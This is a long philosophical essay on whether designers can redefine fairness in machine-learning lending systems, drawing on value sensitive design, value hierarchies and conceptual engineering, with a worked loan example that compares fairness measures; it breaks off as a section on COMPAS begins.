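# Can Fairness in Machine Learning Be Redefined by Design?

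## How designers turn a value into technical requirements

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing concepts and then revising, replacing, creating or dropping them. Philosophers have applied it to concepts such as freedom, marriage and race. In design for values, a practice from the ethics of technology, designers translate a moral value, such as privacy or safety, step by step into things an engineer can build and test. Both practices apply to fairness in machine learning, in which programs learn from past records to make predictions. Banks, employers and courts use such predictions to make decisions about people, and the public expects those decisions to be fair. People disagree about what fairness requires, so engineers building a fair system have to decide what "fair" means in it, or have someone decide for them. It is less clear whether they can also improve on the word's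 current meaning.

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay, and a director tells the data team to make it fair to women and men. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 80 men and 60 women would repay. A model that predicts this perfectly would approve everyone who would repay, but it would approve men more often than women. If the director meant equal approval rates, the team must change at least 20 of those decisions by refusing men who would repay, lending to women who would default, or doing some of both. Lending to people who default can also hurt them, because *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that default harms a borrower's later chances of credit. The director may instead have wanted the team only to leave gender out of the data, or to give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. The instruction fits all of these readings, and each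 requires a different system.

A concept is the general idea a word expresses. The director and the data team share the concept of fairness even if they disagree about everything it requires. A conception is one specific interpretation of a concept. John Rawls's two principles are a conception of justice, and "People who would make equally good use of a benefit should have equal chances of getting it" is a conception of fairness. A fairness measure is a quantity that analysts compute from a system's outputs to show how fair the system is, such as the gap in approval rates between women who would repay and men who would repay. A small gap is evidence of fairness only to someone who already accepts the conception behind the measure.

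*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argues that no conception of fairness is the natural one. Lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists use the same word for different things, and each conception exists because somebody made it by writing a definition, an equation or a line of code. If that is right, the lender's team will build some conception into the model whether or not anyone discusses it.

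Laypeople can also turn their ideas of fairness into measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people without AI training a credit-rating model built on 1,000 German loan records and asked them what fairness meant to them. With a prototype tool and a researcher's help, the participants turned their answers into criteria that a computer could check. One participant looked at foreign workers who had paid late in the past but whose credit was actually good, and measured the share of them that the model rated as good. The tool also accepted rules about procedure, such as giving gender no weight. Because the researchers had explained eight standard measures beforehand, the criteria do not show what people would devise unaided. In an earlier credit-rating study, *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants set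 their own limits on acceptable unfairness and chose different measures for different features, so even one person's idea of fair credit may not fit into one measure.

Three claims about what designers can do with such material are easy to confuse. The most modest is that designers can choose a conception of fairness already in circulation, as the lender's team might, and defend their choice. A bolder claim is that they can construct a conception for a limited use, such as small personal loans, that works better there than any existing one. The boldest is that they can change the shared concept, so that borrowers, judges and journalists come to mean something different by "fair". Evidence that designers can choose a conception does not by itself show that they can construct a better one, and a definition that works well inside one bank may not change how the public uses the word.

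### Value sensitive design and design for values

Batya Friedman and colleagues began value sensitive design in human–computer interaction. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) dates its development from the 1980s, while *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) dates it from the early 1990s. The method rests on the assumption that technology is not neutral, because its moral effects depend on its design as well as its use.

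*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes three kinds of investigation that designers who follow the method carry out. In conceptual investigations, they identify the people and values that the technology affects and work out what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys, observation or imagined scenarios to study what these people need, think and experience. In technical investigations, they build and evaluate solutions that support the values. The order is not fixed. At the lender, for example, a trial of the first prototype might show that loan officers overrule the model mainly for applicants they know. The team would then have to go back and ask whether fairness also covers the officers' discretion.

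*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) follows this pattern for hiring. It sorts the fairness concerns job seekers expressed in online posts into a taxonomy, looks for places where current recruitment systems depart from the values behind those concerns, and proposes changes to algorithms and interfaces.

Empirical work tends to add to the number of conceptions of fairness. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, ran workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets individuals fund small loans around the world. Kiva's recommender system affects which borrowers a lender sees. Employees' ideas of fairness varied with whether they worked most closely with borrowers, lenders or the local organizations that support borrowers. They were concerned not only with who gets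 funded, but also with whether the process was consistent and whether people were treated and represented properly. The researchers responded with a suite of indicators for staff to monitor and debate, instead of the single score a conventional fairness project would have chosen. The study was small, and no borrower took part in the workshops.

The people affected by a technology are its stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the system, as loan officers and applicants do. Indirect stakeholders are affected without interacting with it, such as an applicant's family or the shops in a district where credit becomes scarce. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that in theory every human on the planet could count as an indirect stakeholder. Later work in the tradition narrowed attention to people whom the technology significantly affects, but researchers still decide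 how to rank them, and therefore whose idea of fairness prevails. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, see another weakness in the method, which is that it lacks a link to political, legal and social governance, so a team can consult every stakeholder without knowing who will hold the lender to the result.

Design for values grew out of this work. Some writers, including van de Poel, use the name as an umbrella term that also covers value sensitive design. In the narrower sense, it is an approach from the ethics of technology, developed largely at Delft University of Technology. According to Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, value sensitive design came from computer science and emphasizes eliciting values and including stakeholders, while design for values emphasizes turning moral values into specifications.

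Friedman and the information scientist David Hendry define values as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics. Van de Poel accepts this as a rough description, but points out that some people find it important to treat those of another race or gender differently, which does not make discrimination valuable. He argues that designers should aim at what there is reason to value, so they cannot accept stakeholders' statements without scrutiny. He adds that this does not entitle designers or their clients to dictate the values, and he suggests scrutinizing them through joint moral deliberation.

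### The value hierarchy

The main tool of design for values is the value hierarchy, a diagram that van de Poel proposed in 2013. The top level contains values, the most general descriptions of what is morally worth pursuing. The middle level contains norms, which specify what it takes to respect or promote a value in a given setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to build and check. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a Delft Design for Values Institute post on one of his lectures, reports his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimeters of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimeters over at least 65 percent of the area.

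Designers turn a value into technical requirements through conceptualization, specification and operationalization, according to *Values and Design* (2021). Conceptualization means defining or analyzing a value to clarify its meaning. Van de Poel treats this step as largely independent of the particular product. Specification translates the value, understood in this way, into norms and requirements for one setting. Operationalization supplies a rule for measuring the value, so that designers can compare options. Moral values lack anything comparable to the well-tested theories and procedures that support the measurement of physical quantities, so a precise number at the bottom of the hierarchy can seem better supported than it is.

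Van de Poel illustrates conceptualization with a health app that must protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that data flow according to the norms of their context, so that a doctor may see what an employer may not, the designers have to establish those norms before they build anything. The requirements depend heavily on which conception the designers choose, but the standard diagram has no place for that choice. The Delft Design for Values Institute post makes this criticism and proposes a fourth layer, between values and norms.

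No layer follows logically from the one above it, so people can accept a value and reject a norm derived from it. Designers adopt each lower element "for the sake of" the higher one. According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, the lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that enables it, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Designers can therefore also work from the bottom up, starting with an existing requirement and asking what it is for.

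The table below shows what a hierarchy with the extra layer might look like for the lender. The value is fairness throughout, and the figures are invented.

| Conception | Norm for this lender | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| People who would make equally good use of a benefit should have equal chances of it | Women who would repay get loans as often as men who would repay | On test records of repaid loans, the model's approval rates for women and men differ by at most three percentage points |
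| Groups should share equally in a benefit | Women and men get loans at the same rate | The lower approval rate is at least four fifths of the higher |
| Decisions should follow a proper procedure | The lender judges applicants on their financial conduct and hears objections | Gender and close stand-ins for it stay out of the inputs; every refusal comes with reasons; an officer reviews contested refusals within ten days |

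The error-free model from the opening example meets the requirement in the first row because it approves everyone who would repay. It fails the second because 60 is only three quarters of 80. The third row mostly covers things outside the model, such as letters and reviews. Such social requirements are normal in design for values.

Each entry in the right-hand column also required a decision that the norm beside it does not settle, such as setting a threshold at three points rather than one. Luo and colleagues report that there is no unified standard for such thresholds, though a common practice treats a ratio of approval rates above 0.8 as fair under the law. Test records of repaid loans are also a substitute for knowing who would repay, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. Designers must also define "benefit" in measurable terms. *On the Societal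 Impact of Machine Learning* sets out the four combinations of getting or not getting a loan and repaying or not, and proposes that stakeholders and experts agree on a number for each. In its example, a loan that the borrower receives and repays is worth +10 to the borrower.

Published hierarchies involve the same kind of decisions. De Kanter, Van Daal and colleagues (2024), in *A value hierarchy for inclusive design of heart valve implants*, worked out what justice demands of a new implant that the body gradually replaces with living tissue. Out of many conceptions of justice they took that of the philosopher Nancy Fraser, for whom justice involves both recognition (equal respect for people of every social identity) and redistribution (an equitable allocation of resources). They then found the distance from justice to an implant too great for one step and wrote two layers of norms, one for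 healthcare in general and one for the implant. The implant should promote equal opportunity for good health, its designers should show all potential users equal respect, and everyone in need should have access to it. Each of these norms received two requirements:

- For equal opportunity: a design that accounts for differences between users, and diverse design teams.
- For equal respect: inclusive communication, and engagement with users.
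- For access: affordability and cost-effectiveness, and suitability for distribution worldwide.

The authors also had to specify which differences between users matter. In earlier work they chose "morally significant" differences, but after a published commentary they changed this to differences that are causally significant and morally justifiable. They also found that one value can yield conflicting requirements, since tailoring the implant to separate groups of users may make it harder to keep affordable. They chose Fraser's conception because it gives substance to the aims of inclusive design. This reason is a little circular, since a conception chosen for supporting inclusive design will naturally recommend it. They acknowledge that stakeholders might prefer another conception, which would change all the requirements that follow. No stakeholders have had a say so far, because the work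 covers roughly the conceptual phase.

Capasso and Umbrello (2021), in *Responsible nudging for social good*, offer a hierarchy for fairness, applied to the health functions of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They took the value from a European Union expert group's list and the norms from a set of seven principles for socially beneficial AI, of which they used two. One requires designers to guard against people manipulating the data used for predictions. The other requires them to remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, and proxies for them, unless including them serves inclusivity, safety or another ethical aim. Capasso and Umbrello call this one example among many, and *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, which supplied their procedure, also states that no route from value to requirement is exclusive or exhaustive. Using ready-made norms saves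 labor, but it also brings in a conception of fairness, here the absence of irrelevant data, that nobody in the process had to argue for. Neither norm covers affordability, although Capasso and Umbrello worry in their discussion of fairness that Alexa could widen the gap between people who can afford such devices and people who cannot.

Some critics object to the whole movement from values down to technical requirements. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, draw on an argument by JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves that methods of this family follow an "identify/apply" logic, in which designers first establish what a value is and then apply it, as if these were separate jobs. The critics would have designers treat a value as a hypothesis about the situation and revise it as they learn what it leads to. The objection is stronger against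 a hierarchy that a team draws once and never revisits than against the method as its proponents describe it, with repeated rounds of investigation and a diagram that can be read in both directions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also allow for the case where no technical option satisfies the norms. A team can then use the hierarchy to trace which values a system would violate, and the responsible course is to recognize that introducing AI there would do harm.

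### What it takes for a system to embody fairness

The idea of designing a value into a product assumes that products can carry values. Defenders of neutrality deny this and hold that only what people do with a tool is good or bad. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, discusses two ways of rejecting neutrality.

The older account, by van de Poel and Peter Kroes, depends on designers' intentions. An artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because someone designed it for that value. A sea dyke embodies safety because it protects people from floods and engineers built it to do so. An ordinary knife may serve health by cutting bread, but it does not embody health because nobody designs it for that purpose.

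Klenk objects that this account permanently sets an artifact's value when it is made. If people later put the artifact to a new use, the value it embodies could disappear but never change to match. Designers' intentions are also hard to discover, because many aims can explain the same design choice. And two physically identical objects could embody different values if their makers had different intentions. In lending, this would mean that two banks could run the same code but only one bank's model would embody fairness.

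His own account replaces intentions with affordances, which are the things an object enables a particular user to do in particular circumstances. Most people can sit on a chair, for example, but only those strong enough can lift it. An artifact embodies a positive value if there is reason to welcome what it enables, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose it. An assault rifle makes killing easy, so it embodies a negative value even when unused.

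A loan model may reject creditworthy women far more often than creditworthy men even though its makers sincerely wanted it to be fair. On the intention account, the model does not embody fairness, because its properties do not contribute to fairness. It seems not to embody unfairness either, since nobody designed it to be unfair, so on this account the model is only a failed attempt at fairness. On the affordance account, the model embodies a negative value whatever its makers wanted, because it enables a bank to refuse creditworthy women on a large scale and there is reason to oppose that. This harsher verdict is more useful to an auditor, who can test how a model treats applicants but can seldom test what its makers intended.

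The affordance account has its own problem, because almost anything affords almost anything. Klenk himself cites a comic film in which a man is murdered with a spoon over many years. The same loan model affords both sound lending and exclusion, so somebody must decide which of its affordances count and how likely they have to be. Both accounts also require a conception of fairness before anyone can use them to judge whether a model is fair. The error-free model from the opening example is unfair if groups should share equally in a benefit, but not if fairness means equal chances for those who would repay.

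### The missing method

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use autonomous weapons to show how much design requirements can depend on the conception chosen. The value is responsibility, which means it should be possible to hold someone responsible when such a weapon does harm. Robert Sparrow argues that responsibility requires control, and that control requires that a person can causally influence the outcome. No fully autonomous weapon meets that requirement. For Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Some autonomous weapons could meet that requirement. Both hierarchies are properly built, but the first rules out some weapons that the second allows.

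To choose between conceptions of a value, Van de Poel advises designers to weigh philosophical arguments about whether a conception is adequate and practical arguments about whether it captures the kinds of impact the technology may have, as De Kanter and colleagues report. For the lender, these considerations would rule out some conceptions of fairness, such as one that concerned only the bank's treatment of its staff, because it would miss the impact on applicants. They would not rule out equal chances for those who would repay or equal shares for women and men, and each of these has serious defenders.

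Consulting stakeholders does not close the gap either. A hierarchy can help them see whether they disagree about the conception, a norm or a requirement, but van de Poel notes that people may agree on requirements while still differing about the value behind them. He also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect those of marginalized groups. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven conclude that conceptual work in design for values mostly compares existing conceptions and overlooks the possible need for new ones. They also conclude that design for values has no general method for deciding which conception suits a given technology. They propose borrowing one from conceptual engineering, which starts with the question of what a concept is for.

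## Revising a concept by asking what it is for

Philosophers revised concepts to suit particular purposes long before the practice had a common name. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers says that conceptual engineering includes designing a concept, evaluating it and putting it into use. He allows the engineer to keep the old word or choose another. Much of the current work draws on Rudolf Carnap, who revised concepts for the sake of science, and Sally Haslanger, who revises them for social justice.

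### Explication and ameliorative analysis

Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, used the term explication for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, explication begins with examples and informal explanations that identify which use of the old concept matters, and for what purpose. Carnap then judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be exact, similar to the old concept in its intended uses, and fruitful for theory. Among candidates that do well on these three criteria, he preferred the simplest.

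Similarity still leaves room for large changes. People once counted whales and seals as fish, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Carnap called the biologists' concept Piscis to distinguish it from the everyday one, as Gustafsson (2007) recounts. He accepted that the new concept excluded whales, which were clearly fish in ordinary usage, because it served research better.

Explication can also split one concept into two. Carnap found two ideas behind scientists' claim that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence passes some threshold, and incrementally if the evidence raises that probability. With a threshold of 50 percent, a test result that raises the probability from 10 to 30 percent confirms the hypothesis incrementally but not absolutely. Philosophers who treated the two ideas as one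 could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Once Carnap had separated them, philosophers could choose the one a given purpose required without deciding which was the real meaning of "confirm".

Haslanger calls her approach ameliorative analysis. In a 2000 article on gender and race, she asked how people might usefully revise what they mean by these words for certain theoretical and political purposes. She argues that existing concepts of race and gender help sustain and legitimize discrimination, and she proposes replacements that would help people identify injustice and fight it. A more recent proposal of this kind is the philosopher Kate Manne's work on misogyny, which Koch (2021) discusses at length in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*. Misogyny is ordinarily understood as a trait of individuals, usually men, who feel hatred or hostility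 toward women. Manne reserves the word for hostile social forces that girls and women face because they are girls and women, and that serve to enforce a patriarchal order. By her definition, a workplace could be misogynistic even if nobody in it hated women.

Dutilh Novaes argues in *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis* that both methods have a political side because they can be used for social reform. But they place different demands on a new concept, and a fairness measure has to meet both sets. It must be exact enough for a computer to calculate, but exactness alone is not a reason to adopt it. In *Conceptual Engineering*, Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) imagine a concept of a person that is more consistent than the present one but permits infanticide, and its consistency would give people little reason to adopt it.

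### From a word's function to a design requirement

*Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) uses three case studies to show that philosophers of technology often do this kind of work without calling it conceptual engineering. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven turn this work into a procedure for designers. They assume that everyday words are open-textured, meaning that existing usage leaves their content partly unsettled. A conception, in their sense, is a complete way of making a word precise without changing its topic. For example, someone who defines "justice" by Rawls's two principles is still talking about justice, while someone who calls a thing just if and only if it is hot has changed the topic.

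On their account, the two cases differ in function, which they understand roughly as what a concept allows people to do. Rawls wanted a conception of justice that would supply principles for assigning rights and duties, and a definition in terms of heat cannot supply such principles. Two conceptions share a topic if they fulfill the same function. People need different things from a word in different settings, so what counts as changing the topic also varies.

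They describe each conception by its inferential role, the pattern of conclusions that a speaker is committed to when applying the word. They write X → Y when anyone who says X ought to accept Y. Their example of autonomous weapons, in which Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree about control, then looks like this:

- Shared by both: A is responsible for outcome O → A is in control of O.
- Operational control (Sparrow): A is in control of O → A has, or once had, the ability to influence O causally.
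- Robust tracking control (Himmelreich): A is in control of O → O tracks A's decisions.

An outcome tracks a commander's decisions only if her order makes the difference to whether it occurs in all relevantly similar situations. A single lucky hit is therefore no evidence of control. Sparrow's conception rules out weapons that Himmelreich's allows, but only if "influence" means direct intervention in what the weapon does. If launching the weapon also counts as influence, much of the conflict between the two conceptions disappears. Writing out the inferential roles makes this ambiguity easier to spot.

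To choose between conceptions, designers work through three phases, and they may repeat any of them.

The aim of the discovery phase is to find out what the concept currently does. One way is to start from a central case. The philosopher Miranda Fricker takes the central case of blame to be one in which a wronged person lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault. She concludes that blame serves to make the wrongdoer see things partly from the wronged person's point of view. She then tests her choice of case by asking whether other forms of blame, such as blaming oneself, derive from it. The other way is to trace the concept's history, which helps when no single case explains the rest or when the concept served needs that people no longer have.

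In the justification phase designers ask whether the function is worth keeping. They may decide to change it, as Haslanger does with race and gender, or to drop the concept. Elizabeth Anscombe thought people should, if they could, give up the moral "ought", because it once expressed the commands of divine law and had outlived belief in the lawgiver. When a concept belongs to a norm rather than to the value at the top of a value hierarchy, designers also check that it serves that value. In the weapons case, control matters because of responsibility, so whoever has control should be someone it is appropriate to hold responsible. This check does not settle the disagreement between Sparrow and Himmelreich about who can appropriately be held responsible.

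In the construction phase, designers can conserve a conception already in use, create a new one, or convert one from another field. They can create one by adding or removing inferences, or by studying cases where what the concept describes is missing, such as the ways people lack control over autonomous systems. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn against mistaking creation for conversion. For example, someone still has to work out what follows from calling a system digitally trustworthy, even though "digital trust" sounds like ordinary trust applied to computers.

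Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use freedom to illustrate all the phases. In their example, a nonprofit is building an alternative to Facebook or Twitter, and its stakeholders want the network to respect users' freedom. On the negative conception, a user is free only if no external obstacles stand in her way, so the network should interfere with her as little as possible. On the positive conception, she is free only if she can control her own destiny in her own interest, so the network should help her reach her goals. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven think the function of calling people free is to indicate that they stand in a desirable relation to the powerful. Neither conception serves that function well, because a company may leave its users alone, and even help them, while keeping the power to interfere whenever it likes, and people object to that power. The designers therefore convert a conception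 from political philosophy, freedom as non-domination, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could take back every privilege at will. The resulting norm is a decentralized network, and the requirement is blockchain or some other technique for decentralizing it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the concept's function, which the paper assumes. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say that deriving it is beyond their scope and call their version plausible but simplistic. A function that mentions the powerful will favor a conception about power. If people instead called themselves unfree mainly to protest when somebody stops them from doing something, the negative conception would do well, and the designers would have much less reason to decentralize. The example shows how to use the method but gives no evidence that the method can settle a dispute about what a concept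 is for.

### Three functions for fairness in lending

The lender from the opening example could start its discovery phase with a refused applicant who says, "That's unfair." She is expressing disappointment, but she is also calling on the lender to justify its decision to her or change it. If this is the central case, the function of fairness in lending is to make lenders justify their decisions to the people they refuse.

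Some other uses of the word, such as a friend's complaint on her behalf, derive easily from this one, but others do not. A journalist who reports that the lender is unfair to women may have no particular applicant in mind and may be unable to say which refusals were wrong. This use suggests that the word's function is to protect people who are already at a disadvantage. A campaign group and a bank that have argued for years about lending may want a standard of fairness mainly to end the argument, which suggests that the function is to settle disputes. The history of lending might show which use came first, but not which one the lender should care about now.

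All three functions pass the justification phase, but each has limits. Settling disputes is valuable only if the settlement is decent, since disputes would also end if refused applicants were merely persuaded to keep quiet. Justifying each refusal is valuable, but a lender could do it scrupulously while women as a group kept falling behind. Protecting the disadvantaged can leave other applicants worse off, and they may ask why they should accept that.

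Construction begins with the inferential roles of the conceptions already available:

- The lender is fair → women and men get loans at the same rate.
- The lender is fair → women who would repay get loans as often as men who would repay.
- The lender is fair → every refused applicant can get a reason based on her own finances, and can contest it.

Equal approval rates have a clear advantage for settling disputes, because anyone with the totals can check them. The rule about people who would repay depends on what refused applicants would have done, which nobody observes, so the bank and its critics could argue about it indefinitely.

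Equalizing approval rates can leave women no better off, or even worse off. In the opening example, an error-free model lends to 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, exactly those who would repay. Suppose a borrower gains 10 points by repaying a loan and loses 10 by defaulting. The women's total is then 600 points. If the lender equalizes the rates by lending to 20 more women, all of whom default, the women's total falls to 400. If it equalizes them by refusing 20 of the men, the women's total stays at 600 and the men's total falls by 200.

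The conception that compares approval rates among people who would repay does better when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model approves 72 of the 80 men who would repay, which is 90 percent, but only 42 of the 60 women, which is 70 percent. A lender that improves its model until it approves 54 of the 60 women, also 90 percent, gives 12 more women a loan they can repay. The lender could also satisfy the conception by cutting the men's rate to 70 percent, which helps no woman. Designers could block this by adding the inference that a fair lender does not reach equality by turning away people who would repay. The facts of the market also matter. If women default more often because past refusals kept them from building savings or a business, lending to more of them might protect women in the long run despite early losses.

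Neither of these conceptions does much to justify a decision to the person refused. Knowing that women get loans as often as men doesn't tell an applicant why she was denied one. The procedural conception is clearly the best of the three at justifying decisions to the people they affect, although it is the hardest to quantify.

The method therefore helps the lender see that equal approval rates are a poor answer to an individual complaint, and that anyone who defends them should do so on other grounds. The lender still has to choose which function the concept of fairness should serve.

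### Which functions should guide design

Philosophers who revise concepts by appealing to their functions disagree about what a function is. Some say it is the effect that explains why a concept exists or persists. If lenders keep talking about fairness because it reassures customers, then on this view the concept's function is to reassure, and the best conception of fairness is the one that reassures customers most. Others say a concept's function is what it contributes to a larger system, such as helping the credit market run smoothly. Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that a concept can have either kind of function without giving anyone a good reason to use it.

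Matthieu Queloz ties functions to the needs, interests and aims that users already have and would endorse on reflection. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply that people's concerns may be bad ones. They imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. In this community, there are decisive reasons to revise the concept, but the revision would not serve some members' concerns. They argue that the community should revise it even if those members could never come to see the reasons.

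They propose designing concepts around their normative functions. A concept has a normative function if using it in the relevant circumstances has an effect that gives people good reason to have the concept. The reasons may be moral, or may concern knowledge or people's own well-being. The most important function should guide the design, while other considerations limit it. A kitchen knife, for example, is designed to cut food, but the need to avoid toxic materials limits how it can be made. If several functions are equally important, engineers should serve them all, with one version of the concept or with several. The lender could therefore use approval rates in its public reports and a procedural conception of fairness when it answers complaints.

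Fairness poses a problem for this account that marriage does not. Köhler and Veluwenkamp give fairer outcomes as one example of a moral reason to have a concept. Designers choosing between conceptions of fairness cannot appeal to that reason, because the conceptions differ on which outcomes are fairer. They have to argue in other terms, such as the harm that default causes or the explanation that a lender owes to people it refuses. People who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about how to weigh these as well. Köhler and Veluwenkamp respond to such disagreement by looking for a procedure that can be justified to everyone affected, just as a tax may be legitimate even though some taxpayers reject the case for it. That is reasonable, but it means that a lender whose stakeholders disagree gets its answer from the procedure, and the analysis of functions only helps to frame the question.

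Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, points out that Herman Cappelen, one of the best-known writers on conceptual engineering, is an exception to the field's reliance on functions. The example of fairness gives some support to doubts about that reliance. Everyone can agree that the word "fair" serves to pick out what is fair, but this function rules out no conception of fairness. Many competent speakers would reject a function specific enough to rule some out, such as protecting the disadvantaged. The philosopher Jared Riggs adds that people usually have no idea why a concept persists or what it contributes to a larger system, so their arguments about how to use a word can hardly be about that. Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that people do know which important things a concept lets them do. For example, a couple arguing over whether an emotional affair is cheating both know that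 the word marks a betrayal of their special relationship. This answer works well for cheating, because the couple agree on the point of the word and dispute only whether it applies, but it works less well for fairness in lending, where the point of the word is part of the dispute.

Marchiori accepts functions but thinks they leave too much out. She adds conceptual affordances, the actions, uses and thoughts that a concept enables or constrains for a given user in a given context. She borrows the notion of affordances from the psychologist James Gibson, who applied it to objects. "Disorder" leads a doctor toward diagnosis and treatment, but in everyday life it may lead people to stigmatize someone. Affordances also include unintended uses. For example, defining fairness as equal approval rates allows the lender to meet the definition without lending to any more women. It discourages 25 of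 the 40 women who would not repay from applying, then approves 60 of the remaining 75, or 80 percent, which matches the men's rate. Someone who analyzed only what the conception is supposed to do could easily miss this use.

Marchiori suggests keeping functions and using affordances to choose between concepts that fulfill a function adequately. A concept affords so many things that designers who considered only affordances would lose sight of its purpose. "Fake news" and "disinformation," for example, both describe the spread of falsehoods, but the first may encourage distrust and polarization, while the second may encourage regulation and the assignment of blame. Her proposal makes the evaluation more thorough, but designers still need some standard for deciding which affordances are welcome, so the evaluation is no less contestable.

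### Does revision change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication does not solve typical philosophical problems, because it changes the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that the same worry applies to every proposal to give an existing word a new meaning. If the public asks whether a lender is fair and the lender replies with the gap between two approval rates, a critic may say that the lender has answered a different question.

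Carnap replied to Strawson that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if they disappear when stated exactly. This reply is little help to the lender, because a woman who believes that a bank unfairly refused her a loan has a grievance, and more exact language will not show that it was a confusion.

Cappelen replies that a topic is broader than a precise meaning. People today can use the word "salad" to report what someone in the eighteenth century said about salad, although the word now covers a different range of dishes. As Koch presents the view, a revision keeps the topic as long as people can use the revised word to report what others said with the old one. Koch objects that Manne's account of misogyny fails this test, because it treats misogyny as a social force rather than a character trait, but may still be well worth adopting.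 He also denies that a revised concept must keep the old one's function, because some concepts have bad functions that people ought to abandon.

His second objection points to a tension in Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's method. They hold that two conceptions share a topic if and only if they fulfill the same function, but they allow designers to change the function in the justification phase. By their definition, that changes the topic. Yet Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven describe Haslanger as keeping the concept and changing its function.

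Koch would say that a revision can be justified even if it replaces the old concept. He separates the question of whether a revision is justified from the questions of whether the old concept has survived and whether to keep the old word. Suppose two philosophers persuade everyone to count information stored on easily accessible devices as part of what a person believes. If a third philosopher later proves that this replaced the concept of belief rather than revised it, the first two philosophers' reasons for the change are still as good as before.

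Koch is right that changing the subject is no objection in itself, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp identify something that a revision can lose. If philosophers redefine free will to make it compatible with determinism, but leave out whatever made people care about free will, the original worry remains. Belleri (2021) finds the appeals to topic and to function both inadequate, and distinguishes inquiries that permit changes of meaning from those that do not. These points suggest that the objection applies more to particular answers than to new definitions as such. A lender that adopts a limit on the gap in approval rates as a public standard is free to define its terms and see whether the standard works. But when a refused applicant asks whether the lender treated her fairly, she is asking for a justification, and citing the limit does not give her one.

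Carnap's use of Piscis suggests giving the measure its own name as a precaution. The lender could report "equal approval rates" and make no claim about fairness. But Koch points out that people may not notice that a new word is meant to replace the old one, and that the old word has associations a reformer may want to keep. A lender has an interest in keeping those associations, since customers think well of a "fair" bank whatever it has measured. That is a reason to use the narrower name whenever the measure does not do what the audience wants from fairness.

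## Whether the conflict between fairness measures shows a defective concept

A lender that reports equal approval rates under that narrower name still has to decide what else to report, and several of the best-known fairness measures cannot all be equal for women and men. Such findings make it look as though there are many kinds of fairness, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) observe in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, and this makes it harder to agree on a measure. A conceptual engineer might go further and argue that if nobody can meet all the requirements of fairness together, perhaps the concept is defective and designers should revise it. Unlike the arguments about function, this argument doesn't seem to require agreement about what the word is for.

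### Three measures

Below, A is a person's group, Y is 1 if the person has the property being predicted, and Ŷ is 1 if the model predicts that they have it. A person with Y = 1 is called a positive, even if the property is undesirable. For a lender, the positives are people who would repay, and for a court, they are usually people who would reoffend.

- Demographic parity: each group receives the favorable decision at the same rate. If decisions follow predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
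- Equalized odds: the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same across groups. The TPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the share of a group's positives that the model identifies. The FPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the share of its other members that the model wrongly labels positive.
- Predictive parity: people who get the same prediction turn out to have the property equally often in each group. For both Ŷ = 1 and Ŷ = 0, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, A = b). For Ŷ = 1, this share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

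Many writers use "predictive parity" for equal PPVs alone, and equal PPVs are enough to produce the conflict. Calibration extends the idea to risk scores. For example, 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 should have the property.

The lender's model from the opening example makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity because it approves 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women.

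### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe built the program, and courts across the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It relies on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, housing and employment, but not race.

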